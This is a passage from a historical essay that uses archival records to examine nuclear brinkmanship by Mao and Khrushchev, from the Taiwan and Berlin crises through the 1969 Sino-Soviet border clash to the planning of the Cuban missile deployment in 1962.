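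*China Denies Report That Mao Sought U.S. Troop Massacre*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the Chinese foreign ministry denied the story. The denial is weak evidence, since Beijing would probably have issued one whether or not the story was true. Better evidence comes from a secret letter that the Soviet leadership sent to Beijing on 27 September 1958, which the Cold War International History Project has translated. It summarises what Zhou Enlai told Gromyko on 7 September. Zhou expected the Soviet Union to issue a stern warning and stay out of the war if the Americans used only tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use against forces in or near a battle. He expected it to retaliate with nuclear weapons only if the Americans used large ones.

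This is close to the opposite of Gromyko's story. The Chinese were offering to absorb a limited nuclear attack alone, and the Soviet leaders thanked them for their "nobility" but replied that they could not stand aside. That reply also fits poorly with the refusal Gromyko remembered, although by late September the danger had eased and a promise was less risky to make. A year later Khrushchev told Mao privately that the Soviet Union would not fight over Taiwan.

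The letter reports Zhou's words, and Mao may have said something different when he met Gromyko. Luring an invader deep into China was an old idea of Mao's. The 1950 alliance treaty also bound each country to help the other against invasion "with all means at its disposal", which is very similar to the phrase in Gromyko's memoirs. Mao may have talked about a long retreat and the treaty, and Gromyko may later have remembered this as a plan for a nuclear ambush. On present evidence, Gromyko's story is not proof that Mao asked for a nuclear strike. Zhou's words are still disturbing, because he was calmly discussing the use of nuclear weapons on Chinese soil.

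### Why Moscow kept the bomb model

In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to give China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. In June 1959 it withdrew the offer. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, attribute both decisions mainly to politics. In their account, Khrushchev made the offer in return for Mao's support after the June 1957 attempt to remove Khrushchev from power, and withdrew it because of the Taiwan crisis of 1958.

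Khrushchev visited Beijing three weeks before the shelling began, and Mao did not tell him about it. Soviet leaders did have some warning. Pantsov and Pivovarov found that in July, after an American news agency reported a planned campaign against Taiwan, the Soviet foreign ministry wanted the ambassador to warn Beijing against it. Khrushchev and his colleague Anastas Mikoyan decided not to give the ambassador this extra task, since he already had to discuss a proposal for a joint navy. Mao took that proposal as an insult and shouted at the ambassador.

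During the crisis, a Nationalist plane fired an American Sidewinder missile that landed in China without exploding. The Soviets asked to examine it. The Chinese did not answer at first, then said they were still studying it. They handed it over months later, incorrectly reassembled and missing its heat-seeking sensor, which infuriated Khrushchev.

Shen and Xia describe how Soviet officials then delayed sending the bomb model. They asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom, then complained about its security once it was built. By one Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year, pending an order to send it. On 20 June 1959, the Soviet party wrote that sending it might wreck the talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests, and suggested revisiting the decision in two years. The last Soviet nuclear advisers left China in August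 1960.

Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, gives a simpler explanation in *The Bomb is Back* (2026), which is that Khrushchev ended the aid because Mao's recklessness alarmed him. Zhao connects this with Mao's willingness to lose half of mankind for the victory of socialism. If Zhao means that Mao's 1957 Moscow speech was the cause, the timing doesn't fit. Shen and Xia point out that the speech shocked Khrushchev but did not affect the aid, which increased over the following months. In December 1957 two trains arrived with 60 cars of missiles and equipment, and in April 1958 Khrushchev was still assuring Zhou that the model would come soon.

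The two explanations are closer than they look, however, because Shen and Xia also write that the shelling made Khrushchev fear that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. A speech about nuclear war is harder to dismiss as bravado after the speaker has started a crisis with the United States without telling his ally. The test-ban talks were probably both a real concern and a polite excuse. If this is right, Mao's secrecy hurt him more than his rhetoric did. His orders to the gunners had been careful, but Khrushchev did not know that when the shelling began.

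### The first bombs

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. The same day, the government pledged that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy called no first use. Morris and Sood note that China still officially holds to this pledge, and has also promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

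Mao gave up very little in 1964 by pledging not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States had more than 29,000 warheads, while China had tested one device and had no missile to carry it. China would have risked its own destruction by striking first. The pledge also made the bomb look less threatening to China's neighbours.

Mao wanted a missile quickly, because American or Soviet fighters could easily have shot down China's old bombers. On 27 October 1966 China launched one with a live nuclear warhead over populated parts of its own territory. Unlike the United States, it had no way to fire a missile over open ocean. Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, corrects a widely repeated story that Red Guards launched it, perhaps without permission. Mao and Zhou approved the test, and officials had decided on it at a meeting that Zhou chaired on 11 March, before the Cultural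 Revolution began. Zhou admitted at the meeting that if the worst happened, it would be a crime against the Chinese people. According to a Chinese history that Kulacki quotes, nobody clapped when the meeting ended, and everyone left quietly.

The warhead exploded on target, but this was an unusually large risk for a government to take with its own population. China's leaders took it deliberately, after hearing from their technical experts. The test is also the best example of Mao accepting a nuclear danger to Chinese civilians when he had other choices, such as testing the missile and the warhead separately.

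Even so, China built few weapons. M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, two American specialists on the Chinese military, argue that Mao and his successors thought nuclear weapons were useful for preventing nuclear attack and blackmail but for little else, and that a small number was enough for this. On this view, China kept its arsenal small because its leaders had an insight that Washington and Moscow lacked.

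Zhao thinks that China was too poor to do more. He quotes Mao's remark that there was no point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Even the small programme reportedly took more than half of the defence research budget between 1965 and 1979, and spending on it had continued through the famine of the Great Leap Forward, when at least 30 million people starved. Mao's China also worked on tactical nuclear weapons to use against a Soviet invasion, a project that his successor Deng Xiaoping later cancelled. These weapons would be an odd choice for a leader who thought that the bomb was useful only for deterring other bombs. Mao was not planning for a token force either, since he had told his generals in June 1958 that ten years would be enough to build atom bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles.

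Zhao's case seems stronger for Mao's own lifetime, but poverty does not explain everything. The Soviet Union was also poor and hungry after 1945, and Stalin still built as many bombs as he could. A leader who believes that a few bombs are enough will spend less on them, but being able to afford only a few also gives him a reason to believe this. Mao never had the money to build a large arsenal, so we cannot know whether he would have built one if he had.

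### The border crisis of 1969

The most serious test of China's small arsenal came five years after its first nuclear explosion. On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed, and killed about thirty of them. Most historians think the Chinese leadership planned the ambush. The Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August, and Mao probably wanted to warn it against trying the same in China. The two sides fought a larger battle on the island on 15 March, in which the Soviets used tanks and rocket artillery. Mao then told his colleagues to stop the fighting. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Beijing a few days later, the Chinese operator refused to connect him.

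If Mao meant to frighten the Soviet Union into leaving China alone, he failed. In August Soviet troops wiped out a Chinese patrol on the border of Xinjiang, in the far west. A few days later Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. American newspapers then reported that Moscow was sounding out other communist parties about the same idea. In September a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB wrote in a London newspaper about a possible strike.

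These hints may have been a bluff. William Burr, a historian quoted in a reader's letter to National Review, leaves open whether Davydov was trying to intimidate the Chinese, testing the American reaction to a real plan, or both. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, claimed that the leadership did discuss an attack. According to the extract from his memoirs that Time published as *Breaking with Moscow*, one option was a "surgical operation" with a few nuclear weapons. General Nikolai Ogarkov objected that one or two bombs would not finish a country like China, and that the Soviet Union would face an endless guerrilla war. Mao called the bomb a paper tiger for much the same reason, so if Shevchenko is right, at least one Soviet general found this argument convincing.

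Mao took the danger seriously. In April the party congress had called on the country to prepare for a major nuclear war with either superpower, and Zhao writes that Mao himself led the drafting of a directive for the army to prepare for an early, large-scale nuclear war. People in Chinese cities began digging air-raid tunnels. In his speeches in the 1950s, Mao had mentioned almost no practical preparations of this kind.

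Kosygin and Zhou met at Beijing airport on 11 September and agreed to open border talks and avoid fighting. Mao and Lin Biao, his defence minister and chosen successor, suspected a trick. They feared an attack on 1 October, China's national day, and then on 20 October, when the Soviet negotiators were due to arrive. In mid-October most of the leadership left Beijing so that a single strike could not kill them all. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou, while Zhou stayed near the capital to run the government. The evacuation also included people Mao had purged. Liu Shaoqi, the former head of state, was already gravely ill when guards flew him to Kaifeng, and he died there in November.

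On 18 October Lin dictated an order from Suzhou telling the armed forces to disperse and prepare for a surprise attack. The general staff sent it out as "Vice Chairman Lin's First Verbal Order". By the usual figures, about 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 aircraft and 600 ships moved. The missile force also went on alert, apparently the only time China has put its nuclear weapons on alert in a crisis.

Whether Mao approved the order is still in dispute. Lin died in a plane crash in September 1971 while fleeing China, after what the party called a failed coup. The party then said that he had issued the order behind Mao's back, as a rehearsal for seizing power, and that Mao burned his copy when he saw it. Lin's former secretary said instead that Lin's office had sent the text to Mao, and that a staff officer had added the grand title. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since the party needed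 evidence that Lin had been a traitor for years, and his staff had to clear their own names. Mao may have received the text without having a real chance to object before the army acted on it.

Either way, China was running its nuclear force badly. If the official account is true, Mao's deputy could put it on alert without asking him. If the secretary was right, Mao knew about the alert and later let his officials use it as evidence against the deputy, who had since died. Moscow might also have mistaken the alert for preparation for an attack, at a time when China was trying to avoid one.

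The Soviet negotiators landed on 20 October, and no attack came. The talks settled little, but according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, in May 1970 Mao told the head of the Soviet team that the two countries should fight only with words.

During the crisis, China's missiles could not reach Moscow. Mao may still have hoped that a few dozen bombs would make the Soviet leaders hesitate, and perhaps they did. But he clearly did not fully trust the bombs to deter an attack, because he left Beijing.

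He found another kind of protection in the United States. In 1969 he had asked four senior marshals to study China's position. They thought a major Soviet attack was unlikely in the near future and suggested using the rivalry between Moscow and Washington. One of them, the foreign minister Chen Yi, also proposed high-level talks with the Americans. Ambassadors met in Warsaw in January 1970, Henry Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and President Nixon followed in February 1972. Mao had treated the United States as his main enemy for twenty years. He could reverse this policy quickly because he faced few constraints, as he had when he picked a fight with the Soviet Union.

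### The purge of the weapons scientists

Mao's politics probably harmed the weapons programme more in these years than the Soviet Union did. The trouble began before the 1966 missile test, when Red Guards were seizing trains all over China. Kulacki describes how officials at the nuclear base in Qinghai, a remote western province, telephoned Zhou and begged him to protect the train that would carry the warheads. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the programme, also asked Zhou for an order to keep Red Guard protests out of the nuclear complex. The test went ahead on time, and China exploded its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

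Zhou and Nie could not maintain this position for long. According to Zhao, between 1969 and 1971 the authorities persecuted about 80 percent of the managers in the nuclear research and manufacturing facilities and about 90 percent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. Wu Jilin, the director of the research and manufacturing base, was among those who died. The physicist Shijie Wei and many of his colleagues were detained over assassination and sabotage groups that did not exist. Wei had joined the programme in 1964 and later wrote an autobiographical novel about it. Zhao warns that parts of the novel are invented but finds that its main events match the historical record.

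The persecution began the same year Mao told the army to prepare for nuclear war. A leader who cared above all about deterring the Soviet Union would have protected the people who built his bombs. Mao may not have known how bad things had become at a secret mountain base, but he had made it very dangerous for anyone there to complain.

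## Records of Khrushchev's decisions on Berlin, 1958–1961

Khrushchev had to explain himself to colleagues who could remove him, and an official usually took notes when he did. The evidence of how he made decisions is therefore more direct than most of what survives from Mao's China. Much of it concerns Berlin, where he started a crisis in November 1958 that lasted on and off for about three years.

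Berlin lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany, and the United States, Britain and France had kept garrisons in its western half since 1945. East Germans could leave the country for good by crossing the city, so ADST's *The Berlin Crisis of 1961* (2015), drawn from the recollections of American diplomats, calls Berlin an "escape hatch". Khrushchev wanted the garrisons out and wanted the West to recognise East Germany as a state. George and Smoke (1974) point out that West Berlin was a military liability for the West, but that Western governments thought they could not abandon it under pressure without damaging their whole alliance. Khrushchev could therefore threaten the city easily, but Western governments were unlikely to give it up.

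### Who wrote things down

Vladimir Malin, a senior party official, took notes at meetings of the Presidium. *After Khrushchev* (Permyakov, Dzhalilov and Pivovarov, 2022) describes them as preliminary working notes, and they can be extremely terse. For example, the *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (UMD Digital Archive, 1962) lists seven men's names together above the proposals on Berlin, so readers can't tell who argued for what. Sometimes a stenographer took down Khrushchev's words in full. Two of these transcripts, from May 1961 and January 1962, are in *Band 3 Kulmination der Berlin-Krise (Herbst 1960 bis Herbst 1962)* (Wettig, 2011), part of a German collection of his secret talks. The volume also includes the Soviet record of his 1961 summit with President Kennedy in Vienna, which historians can check against the American record.

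Zubok wrote *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)* (1993) from party and foreign ministry files while the Kremlin's own archive was still closed, and he warned that nobody could write a definitive account without it. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali later gained access to that archive. In *Annals of Blinksmanship*, Blanton calls their first book a treasure trove but complains that other scholars could see very few of the documents and that Fursenko and Naftali did not explain the terms of their access. Khrushchev also dictated memoirs in retirement, but he relied on memory and had a reputation to repair.

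### What he thought a nuclear war would do

Khrushchev became party leader in September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bomb. He later told the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal that he could not sleep for several days after learning the facts about nuclear weapons, and slept again only once he was convinced that his country could never use them.

In March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the premier and Khrushchev's main rival, said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and several colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a draft article that went to Khrushchev within weeks. They calculated that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make the whole earth unfit for life.

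Khrushchev attacked Malenkov anyway. He and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, thought such talk would demoralise people. Malenkov soon said instead that a war would destroy capitalism, which was roughly what Mao told the Moscow conference three years later. In January 1955 Khrushchev used the original remark against Malenkov at a Central Committee meeting, and Malenkov lost the premiership the next month.

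Once Malenkov was no longer a rival, Khrushchev moved towards his position. In 1956 he told a party congress that war was no longer inevitable, and in April 1961 he told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that a war over Berlin would kill hundreds of millions of people. But he did not fully adopt Malenkov's view. In January 1960 he assured the Soviet parliament that the country would survive a nuclear war and capitalism would not. Naftali told HistoryNet that Khrushchev feared nuclear war because he thought the United States would win it, which was not Malenkov's reason for fearing it.

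If Heikal's story is true, Khrushchev punished Malenkov for saying something Khrushchev already half believed. The struggle for power determined what Khrushchev said about the danger, so his statements in those years are an even weaker guide than Mao's to what he would have done in a crisis.

### The theory of bluff

Khrushchev feared war and concluded that the Americans must fear it too. He reasoned that if neither side wanted a war, the side more willing to raise the risk would get its way. He thought he had seen this work in 1956, when he threatened Britain and France with rockets during their attack on Egypt and they withdrew. American financial pressure probably did much more than his threats to stop them.

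Khrushchev also learned from John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state until 1959, who had made brinkmanship famous. He said admiringly that Dulles would go to the brink but never leap over it. Khrushchev did not see his own threats as a path to war. Naftali summarizes that he "wanted to risk war to make peace", because he thought the Americans would accept his terms only if they respected Soviet power.

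Khrushchev had very little of the missile force he claimed to have. In November 1959 he announced that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei, a rocket engineer, recalled asking him how he could talk of producing missiles like sausages when the country had only two or three. Khrushchev replied that what mattered was that the Americans believed it.

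In 1961 the Soviet Union had four operational launch pads for intercontinental missiles, in the far north, and a few more at its test range. Crews could not keep the missiles fuelled because the liquid fuel corroded them. A more practical replacement was in development, but one exploded on its pad in October 1960, killing the head of the missile forces and dozens of others. Another flew successfully in February 1961, but the first units were not ready until late that year. Naftali puts the Soviet force at about a tenth of the American one and says that using it first would have been suicide.

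The bluff at first convinced many Americans that there was a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, which helped to justify a large American build-up. Then satellites began photographing the Soviet Union. In June 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 intercontinental launchers, and in September it cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. On 21 October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States could do as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. He listed 600 heavy bombers, 96 submarine missiles and dozens of intercontinental missiles. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the United States had 6,000 warheads early that year and the Soviets about 300. The Soviet total was several times higher, so the 300 presumably covers only those that could reach the United States.

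### The ultimatum

The best record of what Khrushchev expected in November 1958 is the Polish minutes of his talk with Władysław Gomułka, Poland's leader, on the 10th, hours before he announced his new Berlin policy in a speech. Selvage translates them in *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*. Khrushchev said he would hand the Soviet Union's control functions in Berlin to the East Germans, so that the West would have to deal with them over every convoy. He expected tension and an economic blockade. When a Polish minister said the policy was right as long as it did not cause a war, Khrushchev answered, "War will not result from it." He reasoned that Soviet missiles could now hit America directly, and that "several bombs" would be enough for West Germany, France and Britain.

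Khrushchev acted partly because he was afraid that West Germany would get nuclear weapons and that its economy would absorb East Germany's. Zubok thinks that he also wanted to look firm to Mao, whom he had just been restraining over Taiwan, and that he remembered how Molotov had accused him in 1957 of making concessions to the Americans and getting nothing in return. The last motive fits Hein Goemans's argument that colleagues who can punish a leader may make him more reckless.

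When Gomułka asked Khrushchev whether he would approach the Western powers, he said no. Seventeen days later, on 27 November, his formal note offered them negotiations, gave them six months, and proposed making West Berlin a demilitarised "free city". Anastas Mikoyan, the colleague most willing to argue with him, wrote in his memoirs that he had objected to abandoning the postwar agreements on Germany, and that Khrushchev had broken party discipline by announcing the policy without a proper discussion. Mikoyan had reason to make himself look wise after Khrushchev fell, but his account would explain why Khrushchev retreated. If it is accurate, the collective leadership did restrain Khrushchev, but only after he had committed the country in public.

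Khrushchev was already softening the threat. At a press conference he called West Berlin "a cancerous tumor" but, according to TIME's *BERLIN*, denied that his note was in the form of an ultimatum. A KGB officer in Washington sent Vice-President Nixon a message not to worry, since there would be no war over Berlin. In January 1959 Mikoyan went to Washington and told President Eisenhower much the same. These reassurances made war less likely, but the Americans also learned from them that they could safely refuse.

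Zubok calls the ultimatum "ninety percent improvisation". The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had draft peace treaties ready only on Christmas Eve, and noted that the West would obviously reject them. If Khrushchev had carried out the threat, an East German officer could have stopped an American convoy, and Khrushchev would no longer have controlled what happened next. Instead, he let the deadline pass in May 1959 while the foreign ministers were talking in Geneva, and in September he was Eisenhower's guest at Camp David.

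### Back to the brink, 1960–1961

At Camp David, Khrushchev got the false impression that the Americans were ready to yield, according to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*. He learned that they were not before the Paris summit of May 1960, and he wrecked the meeting after his forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. He still did not sign the treaty with East Germany. He later told its leader, Walter Ulbricht, that signing then would have made it look as if they had broken up the summit on purpose.

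In the autumn of 1960 Ulbricht asked Moscow for massive aid, because he expected West Germany to cut off trade if the Soviet Union and East Germany signed a separate peace treaty. Khrushchev and his planners were astonished at how much East Germany depended on that trade. Khrushchev had been threatening to sign for two years, but apparently nobody had worked out the economic cost. On 30 November he told Ulbricht that they would gradually crowd the West out of Berlin, "but without war". He said he would have to put his rockets on alert, but that luckily their adversaries had not gone crazy.

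Blanton describes Khrushchev as his own intelligence analyst, who preferred questioning visiting Americans to consulting the KGB. In April 1961 he told Lippmann that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start a war over a treaty, and that "such idiots" had perhaps not been born yet. When Kennedy let an American-backed invasion of Cuba fail a week later, Khrushchev decided Kennedy was weak.

On 26 May, shortly before meeting Kennedy, Khrushchev told the Presidium that the risk was justified because there was a better than 95 percent chance that there would be no war. Fursenko and Naftali quote this in *Khrushchev's Cold War*. In their account, Mikoyan warned that the Americans might fight without using nuclear weapons, and disliked Khrushchev's idea of stopping flights to West Berlin. Khrushchev's figure was a guess, offered as reassurance, but it allowed for up to a 5 percent chance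 of a war that he thought would kill hundreds of millions. At 5 percent, taking the same risk fourteen times would make war more likely than not.

In Vienna on 3 and 4 June, Khrushchev wanted Kennedy to negotiate about Berlin, but Kennedy offered only to leave things as they were. Khrushchev then announced that he would sign the treaty by the end of the year, and talked repeatedly of war. Zubok attributes this to anger as well as tactics. Khrushchev had now tied his prestige to a second deadline, with a president he did not understand.

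Kennedy replied on 25 July in a televised speech, announcing more troops and more money for defence. Khrushchev was with John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, when he heard about the speech, and told him that if Kennedy started a war he would probably be the last American president. In private Khrushchev was more sober. A few days later he told the Italian prime minister that the United States was "a barely governed state", and in August he told his allies that anything was possible there, including war. He said that Dulles could step back from the brink and keep his credibility, but that people would call Kennedy a coward if he did the same.

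Khrushchev believed that Kennedy had little power. This undermined the theory of bluff, which depended on an opponent who was both sensible and in control. Khrushchev underestimated Kennedy's power, but he was right to worry about a war that neither leader had chosen. According to Zubok, the risk of such a war worried him more than the number of missiles on each side.

### The Wall

Khrushchev's threats had meanwhile made his main problem worse. According to a CIA history of the crisis, each increase in tension led more East Germans to leave while they still could, which damaged the economy and put more pressure on him to act. About 30,000 left in July 1961. Khrushchev had earlier resisted Ulbricht's requests to close the border, but now he agreed.

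Zubok, working mainly from Khrushchev's memoirs, writes that Khrushchev made the decision on the spur of the moment after his talk with McCloy, using a map of Berlin so poor that he had to send for another. Later research dates his consent to early or mid-July. If this is right, Kennedy's speech cannot have caused the decision, although it may have confirmed it. Zubok also found that Khrushchev ordered his ambassador in East Berlin to keep the plan secret even from other members of the Presidium, so Mikoyan had no chance to object.

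On 1 August Khrushchev went over the plan with Ulbricht. In the UMD Digital Archive's translation, he proposed that Soviet troops lay a ring around Berlin and that East German troops control it, to stop the refugees and put pressure on the West. Soviet tanks would dig in along the West German border "secretly so that the West will notice it". He added that there would be war if the West forced it on them.

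East German forces closed the border in the early hours of 13 August, at first mostly with barbed wire. Khrushchev risked a violent clash in the middle of Berlin, but he limited the danger by building on his own side of the border and leaving the Western garrisons and their supply routes alone. The Atlantic Council argues that Kennedy had signalled since the Vienna summit that he would accept a move like this. The Wall solved the refugee problem by locking in some 17 million people.

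Wettig thinks Khrushchev expected to remove the barrier once he had all of Berlin, and gave up that goal only because the Americans would not be intimidated and East Germany could not survive a West German embargo. In this interpretation, strong emotions and personal ideas drove him, but he still did not dare to confront the Americans. At the party congress that opened on 17 October, he dropped the deadline for the treaty.

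### Tanks and a very large bomb

Ten days later American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall. The dispute was about whether American officials had to show their papers to East German police. The officials refused, and Lucius Clay, Kennedy's representative in the city, had sent tanks to support them. Clay had also ordered soldiers to practise breaking through a replica of the Wall, and Soviet intelligence wrongly told Khrushchev that Clay was about to break through the real one.

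Khrushchev wanted to defend the new border, and perhaps to show the congress that he had not become weak. He risked a frightened tank crew opening fire. After about sixteen hours, and secret messages between him and Kennedy, he pulled his tanks back first, and the American tanks left soon afterwards. In his memoirs he says he expected this, because the Americans were looking for a way out and could not turn around while Soviet guns were pointing at them. The order was sensible, though it hurt his pride a little. It also relied on Kennedy being able to control Clay, which Khrushchev had doubted in August.

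On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons over the Arctic, the largest ever. Khrushchev had announced it at the congress in the same speech in which he dropped the deadline. In July the physicist Andrei Sakharov had passed him a note arguing against new tests, and at a dinner Khrushchev told him in front of the other guests to leave politics to the politicians. The designers had halved the bomb's power to reduce fallout. It was almost useless as a weapon, because it was so heavy that the only bomber able to carry it had little chance of reaching an American target. But it was a conspicuous show of strength at a time when Khrushchev was retreating over Berlin and Gilpatric was exposing his boasts about missiles.

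### A glass filled to the brim

On 8 January 1962 Khrushchev explained his policy to the Presidium. He admitted that the West was at least as strong as the Soviet Union and that the Soviets might not get the treaty. But he wanted to keep up the pressure, and compared it to filling a glass until the liquid bulges above the rim. Surface tension holds the liquid there as long as nobody adds the last drop. He thought that stopping short of the rim would let the enemy live in peace.

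Much of what Khrushchev did fits this image of controlled pressure. He let every deadline lapse, kept Soviet troops out of West Berlin and never gave East Germany control of the access routes. He also restrained Ulbricht, his East German ally. When Ulbricht hinted in May 1962 that he would not be responsible for trouble at the Wall, the Presidium had the Soviet ambassador warn him to clear any action with Moscow first.

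Yet Khrushchev gave this explanation three years after he started the crisis. In 1958 he had no treaty ready, and he did not know that East Germany could not afford one. His threats then drove more East Germans to flee, which forced him to build the Wall. The records fit a man who improvised his way into each confrontation and was fairly careful about getting out. He usually had an exit, but some exits worked only because Kennedy tolerated the Wall and called off the tanks. Clay and Ulbricht had also been raising the tension, which Khrushchev's image of the glass left out.

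The Presidium's notes suggest that the crisis continued beyond June 1962, although Zubok thinks it was effectively over by that month, when Ulbricht seems to have accepted the status quo. On 1 July the Presidium's members were still preparing proposals to halve the Western garrisons and put the remaining troops under the UN flag. Berlin came right after another item on that day's agenda, the talks with Raúl Castro, who had come to Moscow to settle the terms for stationing Soviet missiles in Cuba.

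## Minutes and orders from the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

Khrushchev's plan to put nuclear missiles in Cuba was six weeks old when Raúl Castro came to Moscow in July 1962. It led that October to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union probably came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. The plan is the best documented of Khrushchev's gambles. Historians have notes of the Presidium's meetings, orders the defence ministry sent to the island, and the recollections of officers who served there, so they can compare what Khrushchev decided with what his forces did.

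### The decision in May

Khrushchev said in his memoirs that during a visit to Bulgaria that spring he kept asking himself what would happen if the Soviet Union lost Cuba. On 21 May, the day after the visit ended, he took a proposal to the Presidium. Malin's notes, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962), cover it in a few lines. Khrushchev proposed signing a defence treaty with Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, and placing nuclear missiles on the island under Soviet command. The Soviet Union would install the missiles secretly and announce them afterwards. He said this would be "an offensive policy".

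Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, weighs five possible motives for Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba and ranks two highest: defending Cuba and narrowing the American lead in missiles. Khrushchev had good reason to expect another invasion after the failed one in April 1961. The CIA was running a secret programme to overthrow or kill Castro, and in 1962 American forces rehearsed removing a fictional Caribbean dictator called Ortsac, "Castro" spelled backwards.

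The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but it had more than 500 shorter-range ones aimed at Europe. By moving some of them to Cuba, Khrushchev could double or triple the number of warheads able to hit American targets without waiting years for better rockets.

The other motives mattered less. Khrushchev resented the fifteen American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which were obsolete but close to his border, and talked of throwing a hedgehog down Uncle Sam's pants. He also needed a success, because his farm reforms had failed and he had made no progress on Berlin. Kennedy's advisers suspected that Khrushchev meant to trade the missiles in Cuba for West Berlin. Morgan finds little support for this, since Khrushchev never raised Berlin with the Americans during the crisis.

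Khrushchev's plan makes more sense as an attempt to improve the missile balance than as a defence of Cuba. A threat can deter an invader only if the invader knows about it, so a leader who just wanted to protect Castro would have published the treaty at once. He would not have needed missiles that could hit Washington either, since the Americans could not have invaded an island full of Soviet troops without starting a war with the Soviet Union. But the historian Sergey Radchenko thinks the two aims were probably inseparable in Khrushchev's mind.

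### Mikoyan's objection and the palm trees

Mikoyan objected immediately, though Malin recorded none of what he said. According to HistoryNet's review of a book on the crisis by Serhii Plokhy, Mikoyan argued that the Americans would soon find the launchers, because Cuba had too few palm trees to hide them. He said the Americans would then bomb the launchers and probably kill Soviet soldiers.

Three days later the Presidium met again. General Semyon Ivanov of the General Staff wrote down the result on the back of the military plan (*Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum*). All the members spoke, including Mikoyan, and approved the plan "entirely and unanimously", provided Castro agreed.

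The archive's editors think the two meetings may show that Khrushchev had trouble getting his way. That is possible, but the generals also needed the three days between them to write the plan. Mikoyan's son Sergo later said that his father had doubted Castro would accept the missiles, which may explain why Mikoyan voted for something he thought dangerous. If so, he was relying on a foreign leader to stop a Soviet decision.

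Castro accepted. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the missile forces, had gone to Havana disguised as an agricultural expert. He was an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, and on his return he assured Khrushchev that the palm trees would hide them. Radchenko and Zubok describe this in *Blundering on the Brink* (2023), which draws on newly released Soviet military documents. In July Igor Statsenko, the missile division's commander, flew over the proposed sites in a helicopter. The palms stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground. Statsenko and his fellow officers told their superiors straight away, but apparently nobody told Khrushchev.

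Bad information only partly explains Khrushchev's decision. Mikoyan had already warned him about the palm trees, but he preferred the answer of a marshal who wanted to please him. On 10 June, after hearing Biryuzov's report, he told the Presidium, "I think that we will win this operation." The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 35* (1962), which does not list Mikoyan among those present, records that the members approved a draft resolution and only then asked two officials to examine the proposals "from a practical standpoint".

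Other mistakes followed. The Russian defence ministry declassified more than thirty documents on the operation in May 2022. *Blundering on the Brink*, the Wilson Center's guide to the collection, reports that fuses failed, metal corroded and generators broke down because of the tropical climate. Soldiers asked for help in the spring and summer, but Moscow did nothing until August. Planners had also reorganised Statsenko's division just before it sailed, so he knew only one of his five regimental commanders.

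Secrecy probably made all this worse. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, knew nothing about the missiles, and in early September Moscow told him to assure the Americans that Cuba had only defensive weapons. Nobody could ask him how Kennedy would react to the missiles, though he was one of the people best placed to predict it. The historian Tony Judt wrote in The New York Review of Books that Khrushchev had no plan for what to do if the Americans found the missiles before they were ready.

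### The force and who could fire it

The Soviet Union sent almost 43,000 troops to Cuba, but the CIA thought there were about 8,000. The warhead figures below come from the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that collects declassified documents. The ranges come from Judt and the same archive.

| Weapon | What it could hit | Nuclear warheads sent | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
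| R-12 missile | Washington; range about 1,100 nautical miles | 36 | Statsenko could fire from all 24 launchers by 27 October; the warheads probably left in early November |
| R-14 missile | Almost all of the continental United States | 24 | Arrived by ship but stayed on board; the missiles themselves turned back |
| FKR cruise missile | Targets within about 111 miles, such as the US base at Guantanamo Bay | 80 | Left on 1 December |
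| Luna rocket | Troops near the battlefield | 12 | Left on 1 December |
| Il-28 bomber | Ships and landing forces | 6 bombs | Left on 1 December |
| Torpedoes on four submarines | American warships | 4 | Returned with the submarines |

This makes 162 warheads, of which 98 were land-based tactical weapons. American intelligence never located any of the warheads, and American planners discounted the possibility that tactical ones were on the island.

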